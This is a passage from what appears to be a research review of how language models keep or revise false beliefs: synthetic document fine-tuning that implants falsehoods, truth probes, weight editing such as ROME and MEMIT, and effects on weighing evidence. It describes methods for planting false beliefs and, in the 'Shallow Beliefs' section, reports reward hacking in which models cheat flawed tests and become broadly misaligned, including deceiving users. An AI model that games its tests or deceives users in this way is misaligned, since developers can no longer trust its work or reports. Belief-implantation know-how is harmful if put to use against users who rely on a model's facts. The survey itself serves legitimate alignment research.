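|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1 | 31.3 | 1.8 | −0.4 |
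| Claude Sonnet | 88.1 | 40.1 | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86.0 | 49.0 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 60.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3 | 79.3 | 52.9 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1 | 62.6 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

Llama-3 and Claude Opus have similar thresholds, so Llama-3's greater resistance and greater over-yielding both reflect a weaker ability to tell right claims from wrong ones. These values probably overstate this ability for all the models, because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. A stricter test would compare right and wrong claims that a model holds with equal confidence.

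Accuracy on one kind of case can be misleading. Ranjan and colleagues calculated d′ to measure how well models could tell their own words from the user's. After a delay and without feedback, most models had a d′ near 0. They still labelled most of the user's words correctly because they favoured the answer "user". One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all its own words to the user in 376 of 400 conversations.

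The threshold for switching answers can also move while discrimination between good and bad advisers stays much the same. In the advice experiments, showing Gemma 3 12B its earlier answer more than halved its switching rate, but Kumaran and colleagues found no significant change in how strongly its switching depended on the adviser's accuracy. The visible answer apparently raised the threshold without worsening discrimination. McKay's bias, which favours either old beliefs or new explanations, would also act mainly on the threshold.

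Poor discrimination therefore cannot explain every case of resistance. A model may distinguish good evidence from bad but have a badly placed threshold, or it may fail to start a check that it can perform. These faults need different fixes. Training that only lowers the threshold would leave d′ unchanged and make the model easier both to correct and to mislead. To show that training has improved evaluation, a researcher has to measure H and F before and after training and find that d′ has risen.

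## False beliefs implanted on purpose

When a model keeps repeating a falsehood from its training data, researchers usually cannot tell how many texts supported the claim or how the model would have treated evidence if it had not been trained on those texts. They can avoid this problem by training a falsehood of their choice into one copy of a model and leaving another copy unchanged. This is the closest they can get to a controlled experiment on the two factors. They cause factor one themselves, then test for factor two by showing both copies the same evidence and asking them about unrelated claims.

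The design resembles the hypnosis studies of delusion and has a similar weakness, because training on thousands of false documents may also change how a model evaluates everything else.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning implants a claim by training a model on machine-written documents that all treat the claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) mostly used it on Llama 3.3 70B, one claim at a time.

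The researchers start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the claim is true. For the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios, the description includes an invented economist, an analysis of 14 million trades, and a Swiss hedge fund that used the effect to improve its predictions by 23 per cent. A language model then lists types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks. It generates ideas for specific documents of each type, writes them, and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents averaging about 500 words or word fragments each, and costs roughly $80 per claim.

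Finally, the researchers fine-tune the chat model to predict the text of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document begins with a short tag that the model does not have to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tends to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

The false answers usually began after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Clear, consistent support for the claim mattered much more than realism, and citing famous institutions, invented ones or none made no difference. Varied documents were only slightly better than paraphrases of a single description at changing answers to direct questions, but they were much better at getting the model to use the claim elsewhere.

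The researchers also tried labelling every document as synthetic text meant to make a language model believe something false, but this had little or no effect except on the least plausible claims. Yet when asked whether the labelled documents were trustworthy, the model easily recognised that they were false. Apparently the model does not scrutinise claims during training as it can when answering a question, so it can learn a claim without evaluating it. The only variation that fully prevented the false belief was training on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the claim was true. The model stopped asserting the claim once the instruction was gone.

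### Twenty-four claims and three ways to implant them

Slocum and colleagues chose 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What the model has learned against it |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of the event |
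| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers compared document training with prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For weight editing, which is more often used to correct errors, they chose AlphaEdit. It changes the link between a subject and an attribute, so they had to break each description into single-sentence facts.

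To test whether a model used a claim in other tasks, the researchers asked questions that did not mention it. A model with the false belief that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and document-trained models applied their claims widely, though less often when the claims were egregious. Edited models mostly did not apply theirs. The Fibonacci model built the supposed effect into a trading algorithm and cited it as a reason for finance students to study neuroscience. Document-trained models gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all their documents were in English.

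Prompted and document-trained models differed more when the researchers warned them that they had been trained on something false. In August 2022, 59 per cent of Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. The researchers implanted the claim that it had passed by 52 per cent to 48, then told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The document-trained model repeated that the amendment had passed, "according to verified information", whereas the prompted model gave the real result. Across all the claims, the warning reduced belief only slightly in document-trained models but substantially in prompted ones.

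Document-trained models also usually failed to find the error when asked to criticise a text containing the false claim they had been trained on, except when the claim was egregious. They found it somewhat more often when the researchers attributed the text to another model, which fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models prefer their own answers.

In four-turn debates, Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions and tried to persuade the model that its claim was false. Prompted models often abandoned their claims, while document-trained models kept most of theirs and often tried to persuade their opponent. But these debates tested resistance to argument more than to evidence. In the published Kansas debate, the opponent objected that a four-point margin was too narrow to change the law so quickly, and never gave the real result. A narrow majority can pass an amendment, so even a model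 with perfect judgement would have had no reason to back down.

Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B and told it to examine its knowledge for contradictions, using up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. Beyond that length it repeated itself. While reasoning, it switched between the false claim and the truth in at most 10 per cent of cases, usually towards the truth when the claim was egregious and towards the falsehood when it was more plausible. As in Xu's tests of confident errors, the model had no new information to draw on.

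### Truth probes

A truth probe looks for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* summarises earlier experiments showing that such a direction has a causal effect as well as a correlation with truth, because shifting the activity along it changes whether the model treats a statement as true.

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probes on general knowledge, then applied them to the implanted claims. A claim passed if the probe classed it as true and the fact it replaced as false. Most claims other than the egregious ones passed, whether implanted by document training or by prompting. But prompted models abandoned the same claims under pressure, so a model may not defend a claim that passes.

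In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of these 60 subjects to judge the remaining one. Including true implanted claims made it harder for a probe to succeed just by detecting synthetic text. The probes still identified most of the false claims, but they missed every one about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events just before it.

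Neither result is decisive. The false claims about later events mostly denied surprising things that had happened, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the unaltered model often treated the claims as plausible too. The synthetic documents also contained unusually many words expressing surprise. A probe may have picked up traces of that style, so detecting a claim may not show that the model disbelieves it.

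*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the more general problem that testing whether an implanted belief is real requires the same methods as testing any other belief a model has, so the model might still be playing a role or hold the belief only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues addressed role-play by telling an unaltered model to pretend that a claim was true. It passed many of the ordinary tests, but gave the false answer much less often when doing so would cause real harm. For subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff, the document-trained model gave the false answer in these situations much more often than the pretending model, which is good evidence that it was not just pretending.

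### Evidence against an implanted claim

Slocum and colleagues also gave a document-trained model a web search tool that returned a detailed account of the true facts. Belief in the implanted claim fell substantially, even though argument had barely affected it. When they gave the unaltered model a search result with an equally detailed false account, it accepted the falsehood about as often as the document-trained model had accepted the truth, for most types of claim.

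A search result could therefore overturn the implanted claims about as easily as it could overturn genuine knowledge. Many of the implanted claims are not evidence-resistant false beliefs, because the model stops asserting them when it receives good evidence. There was also no sign that implanting a claim made the model worse at accepting evidence against it. The model showed poor judgement in both cases, because it followed whatever detailed account it had just read.

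The same account had the least effect in the system prompt, more when a user presented it with authority, and the most as a search result. This order is sensible, since search results are harder to fake.

Merely pointing out known facts that conflicted with the claim had little effect. The models often replied that the matter needed "a nuanced understanding" and continued to accept both the fact and the claim. This may be because a single conflicting fact, like the feedback in Jiang's experiments, does not give the model an answer to replace the claim.

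### Why the least plausible claims stay fragile

The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Models also often rejected egregious false claims when the researchers showed them full descriptions of both the true and the false world and asked them to choose between the two.

Some false claims are probably harder to implant because they contradict more of what the model has learned. A false result for a vote in Kansas contradicts only reports of that vote, while an inverse cube law of gravity contradicts most of what the model has learned about orbits, tides and satellites. The invented documents can explain away only some of those conflicts. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the unaltered model gave to a false claim accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the variation in how well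 they could implant it. For one egregious claim, belief reached 80 per cent when the model trained on 40,000 different documents, compared with 50 per cent when it trained for just as long on 2,000 repeated ones.

A false claim can be fragile without any change in how the model evaluates evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training adds 10 to the log odds of two false claims, one starting at −4 and the other at −9. They end at 6 and 1, which are probabilities of 99.8 and 73 per cent. A challenge that subtracts 3 from each lowers the first to 95 per cent and the second to 12 per cent. Only the first claim looks resistant, although the challenge changed the log odds of both by the same amount.

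People with delusions, by contrast, keep wildly implausible beliefs. A model with a strong form of McKay's bias towards explanation would accept such beliefs almost as readily as plausible ones. Plausibility makes a large difference to what models accept, so document training does not seem to produce this version of factor two.

### Models trained to believe what the prompt states

Ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a special part of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim in front of each document, then tested it on claims it had not trained on. On simple questions, the belief rate, which is the share of responses that act on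 the claim without naming the prompt as its source, rose with the number of claims used in training.

| False claims used in training | Belief rate on new claims |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |

The same language model wrote the training and test claims, which probably raised the belief rate. On claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after 100 training claims and 0.6 after 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about nine tenths of the claims, but mostly because it treated them as instructions. It nearly always cited the prompt, so its belief rate was at most 0.2.

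These models were less resistant to challenge than models trained on documents about one specific claim. In one test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative references contradicted the claim. The original model still asserted the false claim after both challenges in 0.6 per cent of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47 per cent. Further training that rewarded the model for using claims without citing the prompt raised the trained model's rate to 55 per cent. But that reward could also have taught the model to hide where a claim came from without making it believe the claim more firmly.

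The models also invented support for their claims. Sutradhar and Roger told one, based on OLMo-2-7B, that Bill Gates had founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When they then pointed out that Apple's own history places its founding in Cupertino in 1976, the model supplied an exact founding date and a street address, and attributed the confusion to a rebranding campaign in 2006. Capgras patients explain away contrary evidence in much the same way. The model had never trained on documents about this claim, so it must have learned a general tendency to elaborate on whatever its prompt presented as fact.

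To check whether the model internally represented such claims as false, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates internal activity into likely words. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the ten most likely at each layer.

| Model | Claim in the prompt | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
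| Trained on documents about one false claim | False claims implanted in other models | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe its prompt | False | 0.013 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to factor two. A model with one implanted falsehood still reacted to other falsehoods, but less strongly than the original model did. This reaction weakened more in the models trained to believe their prompts. When Sutradhar and Roger put simple false statements in the system prompt outside the special section, the count was 1.74 in the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. Training on false documents can therefore weaken a general internal sign of falsehood, but a weaker sign does not by itself show that the model accepts more false claims.

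### Telling real things from invented ones

Another test for general damage comes from Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They asked whether a named thing was real or fictional, began the model's answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

p(real) = P("real") / [P("real") + P("fictional")]

Reality separation is the average p(real) for real things minus the average p(real) for fictional or invented ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the two averages are the same.

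Sutradhar and Roger applied this test to 24 invented names, each paired with a real thing of the same type. For example, they paired "orrenite" with the mineral olivine and the "Ondari River" with the Irrawaddy. The figures for single-claim training are averages over 25 models, each trained on a different false claim.

| Model | p(real), real things | p(real), invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
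| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on a single false claim | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to believe its prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Training on one false claim made the models much more willing to call unrelated inventions real, while their confidence in real things held. Famous fiction was much less affected, with separation falling only from 0.992 to 0.925. A general preference for the word "real" would be a poor explanation because, in log odds, the average for invented things rose by about 4.2 and the average for real things by only 0.4. This comparison is rough because it uses averages over many names.

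Nutter and colleagues found larger losses in models trained on documents about a hidden habit, such as unusual concern for animal welfare. After this training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance of being real, up from 1 per cent. They avoided much of the damage with a method they call grafting. Companies usually make a chat model by taking a base model, which is trained only to predict text, and training it further in conversation and reasoning. Grafting trains the base model on the synthetic documents, then adds the resulting change in its weights to the finished chat model.

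| Model | Training on the documents | Belief that things invented in the documents are real (%) | Separation of real from other invented things (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 25.1 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Directly on the chat model | 95.1 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Grafted | 98.1 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 38.5 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Directly on the chat model | 94.8 | 22.6 |
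| Llama-3.3-70B | Grafted | 97.8 | 66.1 |

When they implanted five ordinary false claims in Qwen3-14B, grafting avoided 73 per cent of the damage to the model's ability to recognise invented things, though belief in the claims fell to 82 per cent, compared with 93 without grafting. A model can therefore acquire a false belief and keep most of its ability to recognise inventions. The tag that Slocum and colleagues put in front of their documents also removed much of the damage, so their models may have been damaged less than the 25 in Sutradhar and Roger's study.

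Truth probes showed a different change. In Qwen3-14B, the probes' confidence in real things fell from 76 to 60 per cent after direct training, while their confidence in invented things rose only from 45 to 50 per cent. Both methods show that the model separates real from invented things less clearly after training, but their results differ on whether it has become more credulous or less certain about real things.

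### General damage or a web of support

A model that defends an implanted claim may have become worse at evaluating claims in general. Or it may evaluate claims as well as before, but have more support for the implanted claim in its weights than the challenge can overcome.

The second explanation fits the resistance better. In the Kansas debate, the model answered each objection with details from its documents, such as high turnout in rural counties. Models without such documents had to invent support for a claim, and they abandoned it more often when challenged, even though their internal activity showed almost no sign that it was false. Detailed evidence also shifted belief in implanted claims about as easily as belief in true ones, which would be surprising if training had badly damaged the model's ability to accept evidence.

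Some evidence of general damage remains, but it points towards credulity. A model that answers as if the Ondari River were real has become less likely to reject unfamiliar names. It should then also be less likely to dismiss a news article as a forgery, so this fault would sooner make it yield too readily to evidence than resist it. The test also doesn't directly measure how the model evaluates evidence, because the model answers without any in its context. Training on documents full of invented people and companies may just have raised the model's prior that an unfamiliar name belongs to something real.

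The dissociation test described earlier would answer more of these questions. A researcher would implant one claim, then give the model true and false documents about unrelated subjects and compare its hit and false-alarm rates with those of the unaltered copy. Comparison with another copy, trained on the same number of documents about a true claim, would show whether any change came from the falsehood or from the extra training. Testing grafted models would show whether an implanted claim remains resistant to evidence when the model keeps most of its ability to distinguish what is real.

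### When an implanted belief does not guide later learning

The tests of belief depth measure what a model says and does soon after implantation. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether an implanted belief also shapes what the model learns next. The study looked at reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this in training can become broadly misaligned and, for example, deceive users or help with harmful requests. In earlier work, telling a model during training that reward hacking was acceptable had largely prevented this broader misalignment.

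Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by implanting the belief beforehand. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, applied this view in related tasks, and defended it in debate. Next, they trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that it could pass only by cheating.

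The model with the implanted belief became more misaligned than models without it. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across four training runs, while ordinary models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. When the researchers instead put the reassurance in the prompt during training, ordinary models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

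Another 19,000 training documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model did not make. After learning to cheat, a model trained on these documents used that kind of moral reasoning much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that their training could add a new association but could not override the old one between cheating and bad character, which the model had presumably learned from much more text.

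The experiment covered only one model and one set of coding problems, and the implanted belief was a judgement about conduct rather than a simple fact like the date of a vote. More documents might also have implanted the belief more effectively. But the result shows that a model can pass the usual tests of belief while an older, conflicting association still affects how it learns. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the year a model states and the verb tenses it uses.

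## Correcting the stored claim

In 2024 Jakub Pachocki replaced Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist of OpenAI. A model trained on older text still names Sutskever. Its developer can train a new model on newer text, continue training the old one on text about the change, or edit the weights that produce the name. All three repair factor one. If generation and evaluation are separate, none of them should change how the model evaluates evidence about anything else.

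### Why newer data do not cure staleness

A model trained on newer text will name Pachocki, but its claims will also start to go out of date after its own cutoff. Suppose that offices like this one change hands every five years on average, and that a developer releases a model every year, four months after its cutoff. About 6 per cent of the office holders stored in the model's weights are out of date on the day of release, and 23 per cent are by the time the next model replaces it, with an average of 15 per cent over the year. Releasing a model every six months lowers the average only to 11 per cent, and even continuous releases would leave it at 6 per cent because of the four-month lag.

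Cleaning the training data helps more with errors than with outdated facts. Xu's group reduced confident errors by removing misleading training examples. But a sentence from 2023 that calls Sutskever the chief scientist was true when someone wrote it, so it should be dated rather than deleted.

### Teaching a model that time has passed

A developer cannot know when someone will use a model, but could still teach it that the present is later than its training text suggests. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with OLMo2-1B. They trained eight versions, each with a different target year, by adding a fixed number of years to every year in the fine-tuning conversations. All eight versions stated a year within one year of their target, but the year implied by their verb tenses matched the target only for 2029. When the target was 2223, the tenses still implied that the present was 2022.

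A date in the prompt is easier to keep current, and Meta's Llama 3 has one in its system prompt. Models use the date better if they were trained with one. After such training, OLMo2-1B nearly always stated the year given in its instructions, compared with about half the time without it. The dates used in training were all in 2023, but the model learned to follow other years too.

These methods supply a particular date. When the prompt has no date, it would be more useful to teach a model that people usually consult it a year or more after its cutoff. That would correct the poor prior in the worked example about the date, though Van Adrichem's experiments did not include such training. The training would not teach the model who holds an office now, but it should make the model less confident in the old name and more likely to search. That may not follow automatically, because most models that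 Phan and Nguyen tested without reasoning still gave abolished provinces when the system prompt contained today's date.

### Training on unfamiliar facts

Continued training costs less than starting again, but it can damage what the model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on questions about people, places and works. They called a fact unfamiliar if the model never produced it in repeated attempts with ten different prompts, and varied the share of unfamiliar facts in the training set. The model learned these facts slowly. As it learned them, it got worse at other questions, roughly in line with

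accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

where accuracy is in per cent, and K and U are the familiar and unfamiliar facts learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. The damage came mostly late in training. A model trained only on unfamiliar facts still answered 95.6 per cent of the questions it had known best if training stopped early, but 55.8 per cent after 50 passes through the data. Stopping early, or filtering out the unfamiliar facts, avoided most of the loss.

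Later work points to forgetting as the cause. An earlier explanation was that training a model to give answers it has no basis for teaches it to invent. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect, a fall of about 15 percentage points. They then taught a model the countries of invented places, some with names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others with random identifiers. If the earlier explanation were right, both kinds should encourage invention equally, since the model had no basis for either. But after a million facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the name-like places and by no more than 4 with the identifiers. New facts apparently interfere with old ones whose subjects have similar internal representations.

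Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss from 15 points to about 2 with self-distillation, which penalises a model during training when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. The model still learned almost as many new facts. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that training models on new facts reduced their attention to the person's name in a question. Adding a few familiar facts near the end of training largely restored that attention.

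In both accounts, the damage is to recall. The tests show that correcting one stored claim can harm others, but they don't show how the correction affects the models' ability to evaluate evidence, because the models had no documents to judge.

### Editing a single fact

Weight editing tries to avoid this damage by changing as little as possible. The best-known method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats one weight matrix W in a feed-forward block as a memory. The numbers that enter the matrix are a key, k, and the numbers that come out, Wk, are the value stored under that key. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) sets out the same steps for another type of network. For the prompt "The chief scientist of OpenAI is", they are:

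1. Locate the layer. Researchers disrupt the model's processing of the subject, restore the activity at one place at a time, and see where this brings the answer back. The best place is usually the last word of the subject, in an early or middle layer. For GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, the default is layer 6, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023).
2. Record the key k* that enters W at the word "OpenAI".
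3. Compute the new value. Gradient descent, which improves a set of numbers by many small adjustments, searches for an output v* that makes the model answer "Jakub Pachocki".
4. Find the smallest change Δ to the matrix for which (W + Δ)k* = v*.

"Smallest" here means disturbing other stored values as little as possible. ROME minimises the average of ‖Δk‖² over keys k from a large sample of ordinary text. If C is the average of kkᵀ over that sample, the solution is

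Δ = (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

For any other key k, the output moves in the same direction, by a fraction k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k* of the full change. A fact whose key doesn't overlap with k* doesn't change. Other facts about OpenAI probably have similar keys, so they are more at risk of being altered, much as real cities were in Kaplan's experiment. The formula also has no term for what follows from the new fact, such as where the chief scientist was born.

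### What the 2024 benchmark found

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, pointed out that the early tests, which made editing look almost solved, didn't check whether the model was wrong before the edit. On three popular test sets, Llama 2 7B answered 37 to 61 per cent of the questions correctly beforehand. The researchers collected over 6,000 questions that models got wrong and tried seven correction methods on three models.

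| What the test covers | Example after the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The fact itself | Who is the chief scientist of OpenAI? | One fine-tuning method scored about 60% on two models, after nearly 100% on the older sets |
| Other wordings | Reworded, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions | Weight edits helped slightly or did harm |
| Implications | Where was the chief scientist of OpenAI born? | Most edited models did worse than unedited ones |
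| Other facts | Who is the CEO of OpenAI? | On two models, five of the seven methods left under 40% of answers unchanged |
| Persistence | The user says the answer is wrong, up to ten times | ROME held up on two models and failed on Llama 2 |

Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, was among the best ways to get models to state that fact, but they readily stopped stating it when challenged. Slocum's group saw the same with implanted falsehoods.

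Persistence is hard to score because a model that never gives up its corrected answer will be wrong again when OpenAI next changes its chief scientist. The challenges in these tests contain no evidence. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) describes two prompts, one stating that the new answer is contrary to the user's understanding and the other restating the old fact and adding an apology on the model's behalf. A model should keep its corrected answer in both cases. A full test would also include good evidence of a further change, and the model should then change its answer.

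### What later tests found

Newer studies test whether an edited model has learned the fact or only a link between two names. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods and then inserted "not" into the test sentences. On one set of facts, Llama 3 8B edited with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that changes many facts at once, gave the new answer for 98.2 per cent of the ordinary sentences and 69.4 per cent of the negated ones. For example, after an edit that made someone's mother tongue English, it would say that their mother tongue is not English. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that editing relies on shortcuts. The failure is not universal, since on another set of facts the model gave the new answer for 77.5 per cent of ordinary sentences and only 6.2 per cent of negated ones. An unedited model might also complete a negated sentence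 with whatever fact it has stored.

The results of their true-or-false test are more worrying. Qwen2.5 7B, also edited with MEMIT, gave the new answer 93.4 per cent of the time, but was right only 37.3 per cent of the time when asked whether the same claim was true.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* that edited models often went back to the old answer when told to choose between old and new from their own memories. Listing the old answer may have encouraged this, since Kortukov's group found that merely mentioning a wrong answer made Llama 2 more likely to keep it. Gu and colleagues also showed that common scoring methods overstate how well editing works. Many tests give the model the correct preceding text at each step of its answer. Without that help, the success rate of UltraEdit, a recent editing method, fell from 89.9 to 58.5 per cent.

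Continued training has a similar weakness. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre taught eight open models a set of invented facts, then continued training them on the same sentences with the answers changed. The models gave the new answers to open questions, but when asked to check statements, they confirmed both the new answers and the old ones. The training text left out that the old answers were no longer true, as real news often does. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 may have the same weakness with the American singles chart. They were less likely to reject a wrong song for a given position if it had held that position a week earlier or later. This evidence is weaker because neighbouring weeks are easy to confuse.

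A model that confirms both the old answer and the corrected one has kept the old claim, even if open questions don't reveal it. The model has not necessarily weighed evidence badly, since it had none to weigh. If it later reads an outdated article, the old claim in its weights could support what the article says, even though the correction seemed to work.

A model can learn a fact in one wording and rarely retrieve it when prompted in another. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), the small model Pythia-410M learned sentences such as "The capital of X is Y" but correctly answered only 2.4 per cent of prompts in another form, such as "Capital of X:". Training on the same sentences while shifting the model's internal state towards the state that other prompt forms produce raised this to 94.3 per cent.

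### Following the fact to its consequences

After an ordinary correction, a model may name Pachocki as OpenAI's chief scientist but still say that the chief scientist was born in Russia, as Sutskever was. Pachocki was born in Poland. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) studied this failure by editing facts such as a person's citizenship, then asking about the new country's head of state. Edited models recalled the new fact at least 97 per cent of the time and could usually name the head of state too, but they seldom combined the two facts without writing out the steps.

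Shi traced the problem to the phrase "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. To answer the whole question, later processing has to treat that phrase as the new country. Fine-tuning had mostly taught the model to output the new country's name. In Qwen2.5 7B, the internal representation of the phrase was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23 per cent of questions before the edit and only 38 per cent after fine-tuning.

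Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

penalty = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the representation of the phrase, and e is the unedited model's representation of the new country in a neutral sentence. A second penalty keeps the representation of the same phrase unchanged for other people. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B and includes CaKE, an earlier method that trains on practice questions written by another model.

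| Method | Implied questions answered correctly (%) | Known facts of the same type kept (%) | Unrelated known facts kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original facts | 54 | | |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 42 | 83 |
| CaKE | 27 | 39 | 82 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 66 | 92 |

Models therefore fail to use a corrected fact largely because of how training stores it, and better training can fix much of the problem. The results in the middle column are less encouraging. Shi edited a fresh copy of the model for each test case, so each correction was very small, yet fine-tuned models lost more than half of what they knew about the same attribute of other people, and even LEGIBLE lost a third.

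Some benchmarks make the problem look smaller than it is. *PropMEND* (2025) reports that 31.9 per cent of the answers in RippleEdits, a widely used test of an edit's implications, appear word for word in the edited fact, so a model can get them right by copying. Training can also make models apply a new fact where it doesn't belong, as sometimes happened when *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) taught updates through stories.

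### Effects on evidence about other claims

Fine-tuning can change how much a model relies on documents in general. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), models fine-tuned with more supporting text in the context used such text better, but generally did worse when it was absent or wrong. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* cites work by Goyal and colleagues (2024) in which training on many answers a model already knew made it rely more on its memory instead. Adding familiar facts to prevent forgetting, as Dang's group did, might therefore make a model more resistant to documents.

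The most direct test of whether correction affects evaluation is by Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5 7B, then showed it passages about 174 facts that none of the edits had touched. Some passages supported the model's remembered answer and others asserted a rival one. The measure was

M = log P(rival answer) − log P(remembered answer)

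with both probabilities calculated after the model had read the passage. If the model judges passages well, it should seldom be wrong when the two answers are far apart. Anand ranked the decisions by the size of this gap and averaged the error rate over the most decisive ones, from the top few to the whole set. The last column of the table shows how much this average rose. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

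| Change to the model | MMLU exam score (%) | Perplexity | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random noise as large as the LoRA edits | 62.5 | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 LoRA edits | 62.75 | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 MEMIT edits | 60.5 | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| Severe random noise | 37.25 | 26.0 | 0.088 |

MEMIT is better evidence than LoRA because it did nearly as much harm with little change in exam score or perplexity, the two measures of general damage. Anand treats the LoRA result as the cleanest because the exam score did not change, but perplexity tripled, and random noise that raised perplexity almost as much did most of the same harm.

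LoRA made the model favour its remembered answers even more, while MEMIT made it slightly favour the passages. In signal-detection terms, both seem to have reduced discrimination while moving the threshold in opposite directions. Counting how often the model followed a document would not have revealed that both edits reduced discrimination. When a search system supplied a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for each question, the accuracy of open-ended answers also fell, from 59.2 per cent to 47.1 per cent after the LoRA edits and 45.4 per cent after the MEMIT edits.

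Heavy editing of factor one can therefore impair factor two on unrelated subjects. This counts against a clean separation between the two factors, though distinct processes can still share weights that a large edit disturbs. The edits came from CounterFact, a dataset whose new answers are deliberately false, so Anand in effect implanted 1,000 falsehoods. Making 1,000 true updates might do less harm. The effect also appeared in a second model, Mistral 7B, but the size of the effect varied threefold with the order of the edits.

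No published study appears to have made the same measurement after a single true correction, which is the case that matters most for the two-factor account. Shi's results show that one small edit can damage neighbouring facts. It is not known whether such an edit also changes how a model judges a document about something else.

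## Improving how evidence is weighed

A repair aimed at factor two changes how the model handles evidence against a stored claim but leaves the claim itself in place. A good repair should help the model distinguish true documents from false ones without changing the answers it gives when it has no documents. The smallest interventions change only how the model selects words, while the largest adds a second network to do the checking.

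### Amplifying what the document adds

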